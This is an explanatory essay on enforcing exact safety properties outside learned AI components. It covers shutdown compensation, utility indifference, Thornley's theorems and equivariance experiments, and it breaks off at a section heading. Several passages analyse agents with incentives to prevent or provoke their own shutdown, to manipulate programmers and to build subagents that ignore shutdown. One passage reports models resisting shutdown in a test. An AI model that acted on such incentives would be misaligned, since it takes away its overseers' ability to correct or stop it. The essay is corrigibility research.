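# Enforcing exact safety properties outside the learned parts of an AI system

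## Learned components, fixed mechanisms and exact properties

Most AI systems contain parts that engineers train on data and parts that they write by hand. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training. A fixed mechanism behaves as its designers specified, and training cannot change it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which joins one or more models to other components such as a chat interface.

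The division between learned and fixed components matters for safety because some proposed safety properties work only if they hold exactly, or almost exactly. One example is a payment that leaves an agent with nothing to gain from either preventing or causing its own shutdown. Training tends to produce only approximations of such properties. One response is to build them into the structure of the network, or into hand-written code around it, instead of having the system learn them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued along these lines that researchers should look for systems whose obedience to a shutdown command depends on one small verified module, rather than on all of the system's beliefs and values being correct.

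### Networks, training and agents

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, write this as a_i = RELU(Σ_j w_ij a_j + b_i), where RELU replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training changes the weights and biases.

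To train a network, engineers need a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) gives the squared difference between output and target as an example. Gradient descent computes the direction of weight change that would lower the loss fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats.

An example with one weight shows why the result is usually an approximation. Suppose the weight w starts at 0, the right value is 3, and the loss is (w − 3)². With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining error. After ten steps w is about 2.68, and after fifty it is about 2.99996. The error keeps shrinking, but in exact arithmetic it never reaches zero. Real training has far more weights and noisy data, and engineers stop it long before the steps become this small.

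An agent is a system that chooses actions, and its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called a reward after its actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards.

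The matching idea in decision theory is the expected-utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. For example, an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5. The maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats choosing the policy with the highest expected total reward as an instance of the same principle. A trained network need not behave like a perfect maximiser, but the idealisation is useful because its incentives are easy to calculate.

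### An agent with a shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out a small model that serves as a running example here. An agent takes an action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent then takes a final action. The first action might be ordinary work, or it might be an attempt to disable the button or talk the programmers out of pressing it. For almost any goal, an agent can achieve more by continuing to run, so a maximiser has some reason to interfere.

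The philosopher Elliott Thornley formulates the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when a button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that existing arguments show this to be as hard as many researchers think, at least where a catastrophe is at stake. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respect for human preferences. The example does not depend on settling that dispute. Soares and colleagues offered the model as a simple case in which the incentives are easy to see, and never expected to build such buttons into real agents.

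Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility if it carries on, and its designers give it c units, called shutdown compensation, if it shuts down. If c is 9, the agent gains by preventing the shutdown button from being pressed. If c is 11, it gains by getting itself shut down, and it might do something harmful to provoke the programmers into pressing the button. If c is 10, it values the two outcomes equally, which is the aim of the design principle called utility indifference.

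### Exact properties and knife-edge properties

An exact property holds with zero error for every input in a stated set. Holding on 99.9% of those inputs, or on every input tested, is not enough. The choice of set matters because a property can be exact for quarter-turns of a picture but fail for a 45-degree turn.

A knife-edge property is one that loses its safety benefit when some quantity is slightly too high or too low. This fragility is distinct from exactness.

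A robot can limit its motor speed by passing it through a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives a result between 0 and 1 for any number z. The speed can then never exceed its maximum. This property is exact, although a motor running a thousandth over the limit would probably do no harm. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) lists the sigmoid among the ways to get elementary bounds with little computation, and adds that such functions cannot express more complicated limits that tie several outputs together.

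Shutdown compensation, by contrast, is fragile, and its designers may be unable to get it exactly right. The correct compensation equals the utility the agent expects from carrying on. Soares and colleagues point out that this figure may be unknown when the agent is built and may vary wildly afterwards. If the agent wins a lottery and its expected utility rises from 10 to 50, compensation fixed at 10 goes from exactly right to far too low.

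A quantity's tolerance range is the interval within which it can err without changing which action the agent prefers. For the payment, this range depends on how much effort it takes the agent to tamper with the button. If tampering takes a lot of effort, a payment of 9.99 may work as well as 10. Soares and colleagues note that the payment has to be closer to the exact figure as tampering gets easier.

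Discussions of knife-edge properties often describe the target as having "measure zero". Suppose c can be any point on a line from 0 to 20, and only 10 works. The point 10 fits inside every interval around it, however narrow, so its length, or measure, is zero. A value drawn uniformly at random from the line therefore has probability zero of hitting 10, although a hit is possible. With a tolerance range, the target has some length, and a random draw has a positive probability of landing in it.

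Gradient descent can move towards a target even if the target has measure zero, because it follows decreases in the loss rather than drawing at random. Whether training reaches the target exactly or only gets close depends on the shape of the loss around it.

### Invariance and equivariance

Symmetry supplies clean examples of exact properties, because a short equation states what "exact" means. Let x be an input, g a transformation such as a quarter-turn, and f a network. The network is equivariant if

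f(gx) = g f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in the stated set. Transforming the input first and then applying the network gives the same result as applying the network first and then transforming the output. The network is invariant if f(gx) = f(x), so that the transformation makes no difference to the output at all. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which g leaves the output alone.

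Suppose the agent sees its shutdown button through a camera. One network classifies the image as "pressed" or "not pressed". If the image is rotated by 90 degrees, the output should stay the same, which is called invariance. Another network marks the pixels that belong to the button. If the image is rotated, the marked area should rotate with it, which is called equivariance. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* makes the same contrast between classifying an image and segmenting it, which means labelling each pixel.

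Della Libera, Golkov and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for 2D and 3D Rotatable Data*, call equivariance exact when its defining equation holds strictly and approximate when it holds only roughly, for instance because a network learned it. Convolutional image networks have one kind of equivariance from the start. They slide the same small filters across the whole picture, so when an object moves, the network's response to it moves too. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025) notes that ordinary convolutional networks are not equivariant to rotations in the same way. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, observe that if such a network learns rotated copies of the same filter, the filter responses taken together become equivariant. The equivariance would be exact only if the copies matched exactly.

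### Four places where a property can live

Designers can put a property into the training objective, the network's structure, a formula that combines learned outputs, or a wrapper. The shutdown agent can illustrate all four.

Designers usually put a safety requirement in the training objective. They add a penalty to the loss, so that training minimises the ordinary loss plus ρ times the amount of violation, where ρ sets how heavily violations count. For the shutdown agent, they might reward stopping on command and penalise any interference with the button. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) point out in *HardNet++* that penalties during training do not guarantee that a network will satisfy the constraint when it is in use.

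Whether a penalty enforces a constraint exactly depends on its form. According to *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), a penalty on the square of the violation is generally exact only as its coefficient ρ grows without limit, while a penalty proportional to the violation may be exact at a finite ρ. For example, suppose a weight w fits the data best at 1, but the designers want it to be 0. Minimising (w − 1)² + ρw² gives w = 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.01 when ρ is 99 and is above zero for any finite ρ. Minimising (w − 1)² + ρ|w| gives exactly zero once ρ is 2 or more, because the slope of the linear penalty does not shrink as w approaches zero.

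Training can produce an exact result, but it is harder to make that result hold for every input. In a curve-fitting experiment in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, the penalty fell to zero at the grid points where training checked the constraint, but violations persisted elsewhere.

Behavioural tests of trained models have a similar limit. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen now-superseded models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. When instructed to comply, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. The most emphatic instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. Thorstad reasonably reads most of these results as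 evidence against widespread resistance. But even a 0% rate describes only the trials that were run, and an exact property must also hold in untested cases.

Building a property into a network's structure restricts which functions the network can represent. *Equivariant neural networks* illustrates this by fitting the cubic y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³ to a curve that is symmetric about x = 0. An ordinary fit has to learn that w₁ and w₃ are zero, and the weights that meet this condition form a two-dimensional plane of measure zero in the four-dimensional space of weights. If the designers delete those two terms, every curve the model can produce is symmetric, whatever values training gives the remaining weights.

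Building quarter-turn symmetry into a button-reading network would guarantee the same answer at all four orientations. That answer might still be wrong, because accuracy depends on what the network learned.

Structure can enforce limits as well as symmetries. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a trainable layer that keeps outputs within linear constraints for all inputs. *HardNet++* uses a layer that repeatedly corrects the output and, under certain regularity conditions, brings violations of nonlinear constraints below any tolerance the designers choose. This guarantee is not exact, but it may be enough if the tolerance range is known.

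A formula can also carry the property, with learned components supplying only the numbers that go into it. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent receives its ordinary utility U_N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives a shutdown utility U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

correction(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

Here E is the expected value, given the condition after the bar. If the agent expects 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, the correction is 8 and both branches come to 10. If the value it expects from carrying on rises to 50, the correction becomes 48. Because the correction changes with the agent's expectations, it works where a fixed amount failed.

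The formula still needs the two expectations as inputs. Carey describes a version in which the shutdown reward equals what the agent expects to receive if it is not shut down. The subtraction is then exact, but it makes only the agent's estimates equal, and the true values may differ. How much an error matters depends partly on whether the agent chooses its actions using the same estimates that the formula uses.

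A wrapper is a fixed mechanism that stands between a learned component and its inputs or outputs. The simplest wrapper for the shutdown agent is an override, which is code that reads the button and replaces the agent's chosen action with shutdown if someone has pressed it. It works even if the agent's goals are badly wrong, provided the signal arrives and the code is intact. An action filter is more general. It checks every proposed action against a rule and blocks or replaces those that break it.

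Code that shuts down a simple agent when someone presses a button is easy to build, as Soares and colleagues acknowledge. It gets harder once an agent can disable the code, keep people away from the button or build a successor without one. They also object in principle to restraining an agent that still has a reason to resist, because it may find a way around limits that looked solid to its makers. They would rather remove the reason through compensation, but that method needs near-exact numbers.

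Designers also cannot move every safety property out of what the system learns. A fixed mechanism can enforce only a rule that someone has written down, using signals that the code can read. It can enforce "Stop when the button signal is 1", but not "Do not manipulate the programmers", because no one has a definition that covers every way of influencing a person's beliefs. Soares and colleagues expect a capable agent under a penalty for deception to look for the ways that the penalty's definition misses. Any proposed safety property therefore raises two questions: can designers move it out of what the system learns, and what exactly does the move guarantee?

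## Why shutdown compensation must be almost exact

Soares and colleagues prove that shutdown compensation can be too low or too high, and their proofs show how much error designers can tolerate.

### The three-step model

The agent acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. For each possible first action, the agent assigns a probability to the programmers pressing the button, and it chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function U.

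The programmers build U from two parts. U_N is their first attempt at writing down their goals, and they do not trust it. U_S rewards shutdown: it pays a high amount for any final action that shuts the agent down and a lower amount for any other. Soares and colleagues list five desiderata for the combination:

1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent the press.
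3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
4. U gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

They know of no function that meets all five. The simplest combination applies U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when someone does. This meets the first desideratum as long as U_S assigns more utility to shutting down after a press than to carrying on. On its own, U_S expresses the same preferences whether it assigns shutdown a utility of 1 or 1,000, because adding a constant to every utility doesn't change their order. The amount matters only once U combines the two functions, because the agent can then compare a future with a press to a future without one.

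### Deriving the tolerance range

Let c be the payment for shutting down, v(a) the value of a first action a if no press follows, and p(a) the probability of a press after a. The expected utility of a is then

(1 − p(a)) · v(a) + p(a) · c

Compare a default action d with a manipulative action m, which makes a press less likely but does less for the agent's ordinary goal. Let χ be the cost of manipulating, v(d) − v(m), and let δ be the drop in the probability of a press, p(d) − p(m). Subtracting the expected utility of d from that of m gives

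δ · (v(m) − c) − (1 − p(d)) · χ

The first term is the agent's gain from an extra chance δ of receiving v(m) instead of c. The second is the cost χ, weighted by the probability that no press would have come anyway. The agent prefers to manipulate when the difference is positive, which happens when

c < v(m) − (1 − p(d)) · χ / δ

This is the threshold in Theorem 1. For any such manipulative action, a low enough payment makes the agent prefer that action to the default. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where m raises the probability of a press by δ. The agent then prefers m to the default when c is above v(m) + (1 − p(d)) · χ / δ.

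Suppose the agent has three possible first actions:

| First action | Value if no press follows | Probability of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Prevent the press | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Cause the press | 9.9 | 0.75 | 2.475 + 0.75c |

Preventing the press beats the default if c is below 9.8, and causing it beats the default if c is above 10.1, so the tolerance range is 9.8 to 10.1. Soares and colleagues recommend setting c to the most utility the agent could get without a press, which here is 10.

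With the same probabilities but a different cost χ, the range runs from 10 − 2χ to 10 + χ:

| Cost of manipulating | Safe payments |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.8 to 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 9.98 to 10.01 |
| 0.001 | 9.998 to 10.001 |
| 0 | 10 only |

When the agent loses no utility by manipulating the button, the range of acceptable compensation shrinks to a single value. Even at that value, the three actions have the same expected utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer leaving the button alone over tampering with it.

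The range also depends on how well the manipulation works. Suppose an action carries a penalty of 0.1 but only cuts the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.45. The action is attractive only if c is below 8.9. The limit is set by the effective method with the smallest penalty that the agent knows, so discovering a better method can make a safe value of c unsafe.

Higher stakes require more relative precision. If the task is worth 1,000 instead of 10 and manipulating still costs 0.1, the safe payments range from 999.8 to 1,000.1. The designers can then underestimate the right figure by only 0.02%, compared with 2% in the original example.

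The same compensation may also not be safe for every task. If one task is worth 10 and another 12, and manipulation lowers utility by 0.1 in both, the safe ranges are 9.8 to 10.1 and 11.8 to 12.1, so no single value is safe for both. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likens the shutdown command to an emergency stop, whose utility does not depend on the task. For a plain expected-utility maximiser, such a constant utility would be too low for some tasks and too high for others.

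### Why a small error can matter fully

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses a casino to show that these results follow from ordinary reasoning about gambles. A coin flip that pays $100 or $10 is worth $55 on average. A gambler should accept a cut in the top prize to $90 if its probability rises to 75%, because the new gamble is worth $70. But suppose the casino puts $100 in a red box and $100 in a blue one, and a coin flip decides which box the gambler gets. Because the boxes hold the same amount, the gambler has no reason to give up money to change the odds. If raising the chance of the red box to 75% also cuts the blue box to $90, the average falls from $100 to $97.50.

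A maximiser takes the action with the higher expected utility, however small the difference. In the example above, a payment of 9.79 makes the default worth 9.895, while preventing the press is worth 9.9. The agent therefore prevents the press for a gain of only 0.005, and the programmers' chance of shutting it down falls from one half to zero. A payment of 0 would increase the gain to 4.9 but have the same result.

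An error in shutdown compensation does no harm within the tolerance range, but just outside it the programmers lose all control over the button. Many other engineering errors do damage in proportion to their size. For example, a thermostat that reads a tenth of a degree too high leaves the room about a tenth of a degree too cold.

Randomness in the agent's choices would make this boundary less sharp, but it would not make the payment safer. Suppose the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(10u), where u is the action's expected utility. At the ideal payment of 10, the default has an expected utility of 10, causing the press has 9.975, and preventing it has 9.9. The agent would then choose one of the two manipulative actions, causing or preventing the press, about 53% of the time.

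Compensation need not be exact, however, if manipulation has a downside for the agent. A range of values then works, and designers who know roughly where that range lies can choose a value within it. They can also widen the range by making the button harder to tamper with.

### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reaches similar conclusions for a wider class of agents.

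In Thornley's setting, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These choices affect only the probability of a press. Under the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one.

The theorem needs six conditions, most of them mild. For example, the agent's preferences must be transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must prefer X to Z. It must also think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of the outcomes it prefers. A more contestable condition is that the agent has no aversion to tampering in itself. Designers could try to train such an aversion, but Thornley doubts that anyone could currently confirm that it was general and strong enough.

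An agent covered by the First Theorem will leave the button alone only if it has no preference about whether someone presses it. The Second Theorem concerns how often a useful agent can lack such a preference. Suppose an agent's run can be short or long, depending on when it shuts down, and the agent can discover from zero to five facts in either. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one.

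If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, adding or removing one fact on either side gives it a preference. For example, it must prefer a long run with three facts to the short run with three, and a short run with four facts to the long run with two. Each short run can match at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference that could give it a reason to tamper with the button.

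This result depends on the agent having complete preferences, meaning that for every pair of options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People do not always seem to have complete preferences. Someone deciding between a week in the mountains and a week in Lisbon may have no preference, and may still have none after the hotel in Lisbon takes £5 off the price. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, where a small improvement to one option would settle the choice. Thornley's remedy is to train agents to have such gaps between runs of different lengths.

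*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* reaches the same diagnosis by considering what the agent should spend resources on. When nobody presses the button, the agent should spend resources to turn a poor outcome into a better one. But it should not spend resources to move between either of those outcomes and a third one where someone presses the button. If it were indifferent between the third outcome and each of the other two, it would also have to be indifferent between the poor outcome and the better one.

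This argument is also weaker when switching reduces the agent's utility. If every switch loses it 0.1, an agent with complete preferences will turn down any switch that gains it less than that, and so will appear to have a gap in its preferences. The argument still applies when the outcomes where the button isn't pressed differ by much more than the loss from switching, as they usually would for a useful agent.

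Thornley's Third Theorem shows why designers cannot assume that losing resources will deter the agent from delaying shutdown. Suppose the fact-finding agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, and that an extra step with no discoveries just before shutdown makes no difference to it. It must then prefer no facts at the first step and 101 at the second, followed by shutdown, to 50 facts at the first step and shutdown at the second. It would give up the resources that could have found those 50 facts in order to delay shutdown by one step. More patient agents will give up more, and useful agents need patience. Deterrence therefore requires that the agent lose more by tampering than it could gain over its whole planning horizon.

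Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds on a walk but prefer to drop it once its owner says so. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could end badly, and an agent that considers this evidence may come to prefer shutdown. Such an agent would not need balanced compensation, because its preference for obeying could be strong.

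The reply works if the shutdown request changes how good the agent expects outcomes to be by its own goals. It is weaker for an agent whose flawed goals give no weight to whatever alarmed the programmers, and Soares and colleagues designed compensation for agents whose goals can't be trusted. Thorstad answers that this lack of concern for human preferences is a substantial further assumption that its proponents have to defend. Whether exact compensation is necessary therefore depends partly on how flawed the agent's other goals are.

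### Indifference and sane bets

Suppose that designers do get the payment right, and that a correction formula keeps it right whatever the agent's first action. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, shows that this kind of indifference has a price. The proof concerns two conditions that both look reasonable:

- **Weak indifference:** if action A gives more expected utility than B when the event happens, and also when it does not, the agent prefers A. It therefore never gives up utility in both cases just to change the probability of the event.
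- **Sane pure bets:** if A and B leave the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.

No agent can meet both conditions in every situation without having circular preferences. In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to which one wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so the country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

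| Courier's destination | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, the better bet is on Southland, worth 0.8 compared with 0.1 for a bet on Northland. But sending the same bet to Southland avoids the fee and pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so weak indifference favours doing that. Once the courier is going to Southland, the better bet is on Northland. Weak indifference then favours sending that bet to Northland, so the courier is going to Northland again and the cycle repeats.

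For the shutdown agent, weak indifference corresponds roughly to the second and third desiderata, and sane betting to the fifth. An agent with the correction formula lacks sane betting. Audere imagines a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million paperclips if someone does. A paperclip-maximising agent with exact compensation takes the bet no matter how likely a press is, because the correction compensates it for the loss if the button is pressed.

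A reader commenting on Audere's post questions whether sane betting is desirable. Suppose an AI can raise human intelligence through careful research, or faster through a virus that also makes people love the AI. Under either plan, the programmers would almost certainly not press the shutdown button, so an AI that meets the condition would prefer the virus, even though the virus works by removing their wish to press it. The objection shows that an unchanged probability of shutdown is a poor test for manipulation, but the proof still holds. Audere suggests looking for designs that break one or both conditions in limited, harmless ways.

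Even exact compensation leaves other defects. For example, *Human Control* (2023) notes that an agent indifferent to shutdown does not prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build subagents that ignore it.

### Can gradient training hit the target?

The argument against learned compensation is roughly that only one amount is safe, and gradient descent gets close to its targets without reaching them exactly. A small error can completely change what the agent does. By this argument, training cannot produce safe compensation, so designers have to supply it through a fixed mechanism.

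Only one payment is safe if manipulation is free. Otherwise, a range of payments is safe. Some researchers think that training an agent to accept correction leaves much more room for error. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's view that corrigibility is a broad basin, meaning that training that rewards deference and penalises shutdown-avoidance may draw an agent towards corrigibility and correct small errors. No result yet decides between this view and its rivals. Even if Christiano is right, the range of safe payments would be no wider, because his view concerns a general disposition rather than a numerical payment.

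Getting close to the right compensation is also easier than the argument suggests. Suppose the compensation starts at 0, the target is 10, and each training step removes a fifth of the remaining error. The compensation passes 9.8 after 18 steps, which is enough when manipulation reduces the agent's utility by 0.1. It passes 9.998 after 39 steps, which is enough when the reduction is 0.001. Gradient descent has to reach exactly 10 only if manipulation doesn't reduce the agent's utility at all. If the loss measures the error directly, extra precision takes few additional steps.

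Thorstad examines a related argument, a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about an agent in a new situation where one option is to shut down. For any reward function that favours shutdown there, they construct another that fits the training data equally well but favours staying on, provided the agent cares enough about the future. If training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the data, the agent becomes unlikely to choose shutdown as the number of alternatives grows.

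Thorstad rejects this equal-likelihood assumption because networks learn general features and apply them to new cases. In Thorstad's example, a model that has learned to leave other people's garden snakes alone will probably leave an albino snake alone too. This is a good reply to the lottery argument, but it helps most where the agent only needs a clear preference for the right action. Shutdown compensation requires the learned values of two very different futures to match closely, and similarity to past cases is weaker evidence that they will.

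A more serious difficulty is that the loss may measure the agent's behaviour rather than the error in its compensation. Designers who already knew the correct compensation could train towards it, but they could also write it into the code. If they only observe the agent's behaviour, they can see which action it prefers but not by how much. Suppose they penalise tampering in an environment where the act of tampering subtracts 0.1 from the agent's utility, and the compensation rises from 5 until the tampering stops. Training stops raising it just above 9.8, where the penalty is zero. If the deployed agent then finds a method that subtracts only 0.01, it needs compensation of at least 9.98, so the trained value is too low even though it passed every training test.

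The correct payment also changes with the agent's prospects. Designers cannot calculate it in advance because, as Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains, they cannot foresee the best plans the agent will find. The timing of the calculation can also matter. Carey found that an agent compensated according to what it expects once it reaches the button may still have a reason to avoid reaching it.

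Some learning methods approach indifference without anyone specifying compensation. In work that Arbital summarises, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied agents whose operators sometimes interrupt them by forcing them to do nothing for a while. A Q-learning agent values each state by the best next state it could reach. Forced inaction may teach it that doing nothing brings little reward, but does not lower the value of the state where the interruption happened. An agent trained with another method, Sarsa, updates on the rewards that follow, so it may learn to avoid states that lead to interruptions. A simple change to Sarsa's update rule removes this effect.

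In these cases the indifference comes from an update rule that the designers wrote, so the agent does not have to find a balancing number by trial and error. But *The Veto Variable* points out that the guarantee holds only for particular algorithms and only in the limit of learning. A deployed agent has had finite training, so its learned values may still slightly favour one outcome, and whether it acts on that preference depends on how much it would lose by tampering.

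## What a network learns when it is trained toward a symmetry

Symmetry is convenient for testing whether training can produce an exact property, because researchers can measure how far a trained network is from being exactly symmetric.

### Data augmentation in a model with two weights

Engineers usually teach a network a symmetry through data augmentation, which means training it on transformed copies of the data, with the correct answers changed to match. When they rotate a photograph of the shutdown button by a quarter-turn, for example, they keep the label "pressed" but rotate any marked area with the image. They may add every transformed copy to the training set or apply a random transformation each time an example comes up. Answers that break the symmetry now raise the loss, but the network's structure still allows them.

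Suppose a model with weights a and b predicts ax² + bx, and the target is x². The right weights are a = 1 and b = 0, and the bx term is unwanted because the target has the same value at x and −x. Unlike in the earlier cubic example, the designers keep this term, so training has to shrink b.

For every example at x, data augmentation adds a mirrored example at −x with the same target. The average squared error is

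(a − 1)² E[x⁴] + 2(a − 1)b E[x³] + b² E[x²]

where E is the average over the data. Because every x now has a matching −x, the values of x³ cancel and the middle term disappears. If x² averages 1, the slope of the loss with respect to b is 2b. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent leaves 0.8b, so b shrinks at the same rate as the error in the earlier one-weight example. If b starts at 1, it is still about 0.000014 after fifty steps.

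Real training is noisier because engineers usually estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples, and some labels are slightly wrong. An error in the label shared by x and −x pushes b up at one point and down by the same amount at the other, so the pushes cancel only if the batch contains both points. If the label errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each batch holds 100 random examples, b stops shrinking at around 0.003 and then fluctuates around zero by roughly that amount. Smaller steps reduce the fluctuation but slow down training.

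*Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) models the end of training similarly for full-sized networks. In this model, the loss pulls the weights towards a symmetric solution, while the random choice of batches keeps pushing them off it. The researchers trained image classifiers on pictures rotated by quarter turns, using twelve combinations of dataset and network. For each picture, they checked how many of the four orientations received the network's most common answer for that picture. On average, 81% to 98% did.

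Averaging the weights from many points late in a single training run cancels some of the noise. This raised the consistency of all twelve classifiers, to between 88% and 99%. In similar tests on molecules, the best result was 99.96%, so none of the averages reached 100%. Weight averaging improved consistency in all nine molecular settings, but accuracy fell in five and rose in four, mostly by amounts that could be chance.

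### Consistent answers without a shared method

A network can give the same answer to an image and its rotated copy while processing them quite differently. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, showed this by comparing three versions of a small image classifier on handwritten digits in four orientations. They left out the nines because an upside-down 9 looks like a 6.

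The built-in version applied the same first-layer weights at all four orientations and pooled the results, which made the whole network exactly invariant. The augmented version was an ordinary network that had to learn the symmetry from rotated images. The penalised version was an ordinary network whose loss also penalised it for giving different scores to rotated copies of the same image. All three trained on randomly rotated digits. The researchers repeated the comparison with images shifted sideways.

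They examined the networks using two measures, logit error and saliency similarity. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The logit error is half the squared distance between the logits for an image and those for its transformed copy. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Saliency similarity compares the two images' maps after turning them back to the same orientation, and a value of 1 means they match.

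| Symmetry | Network | Accuracy | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rotations | Built-in | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Four rotations | Augmented | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Four rotations | Penalised | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Three shifts | Built-in | 96.6% | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Three shifts | Augmented | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Three shifts | Penalised | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

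On rotated digits, the augmented network was only 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the network with built-in symmetry, but its scores changed a lot when the image was rotated. Rotated copies of one digit often landed far apart in the network's last hidden layer, though still inside the region for the right class. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a separate set of features for each orientation. Separate features solve the task, so minimizing the loss does not require shared ones.

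The logit error somewhat exaggerates the difference, because adding the same number to every logit counts as an error even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The augmented network's error on the probabilities was only 0.3. The low saliency similarity is harder to dismiss, although it depends on how the researchers drew the maps. They kept only the pixels with at least 90% of the maximum influence and then blurred the result, so a modest change in the ranking of pixels could change the map a lot.

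The penalty removed almost all of the logit error but lowered accuracy on rotated digits by about six percentage points. Part of the reason is that a network can become less sensitive to rotation by becoming less sensitive to everything. Moskalev and colleagues found that the penalised networks responded less to small changes of any kind in the input. They also proved that, for a network with a single linear layer, maximum sensitivity is no higher after minimising the penalty than before. The proof doesn't show that sensitivity falls, so the evidence for a decrease is experimental.

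The researchers then gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen. The augmented network's invariance broke down with even a slight blend, while the built-in and penalised networks kept their invariance errors low throughout. The built-in network also kept more of its original accuracy than the augmented one. The penalised network did so for shifts but not for rotations, so being more consistent did not always make its answers better.

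*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) investigates where in a network learned invariance arises. Networks with built-in symmetry usually have equivariant layers followed by a step that discards the orientation. A network trained with augmentation might have learned to work the same way. The researchers trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten with built-in symmetry on digits rotated by multiples of 45 degrees. All twenty were more than 98% accurate.

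During training, the ordinary networks' final features and output probabilities became more invariant, but their layers did not become more equivariant, so the invariance seems to arise mainly in the last layers. The main measure in this experiment checks whether each channel, meaning the output of one filter, rotates with the input. It could therefore miss equivariance in a network that had learned rotated copies of a filter, where rotating the input moves the response from one copy to another.

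Kvinge and colleagues found more carry-over of invariance to unfamiliar images than Moskalev and colleagues did. The augmented networks' internal features stayed much more invariant than those of untrained networks, and only slightly less invariant than those of networks with built-in symmetry. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Kvinge and colleagues used convolutional networks and measured internal features relative to the usual distance between images, whereas Moskalev and colleagues saw invariance break down in the output probabilities of a network without convolutions. Kvinge and colleagues still describe the carry-over as mild, and suggest that built-in symmetry may be safer where invariance is critical and unfamiliar data is likely.

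They also found that untrained networks with random weights were the most invariant, as measured by output probabilities. Such networks barely respond to their input, so rotating it has little effect on the output.

### How quickly the error falls

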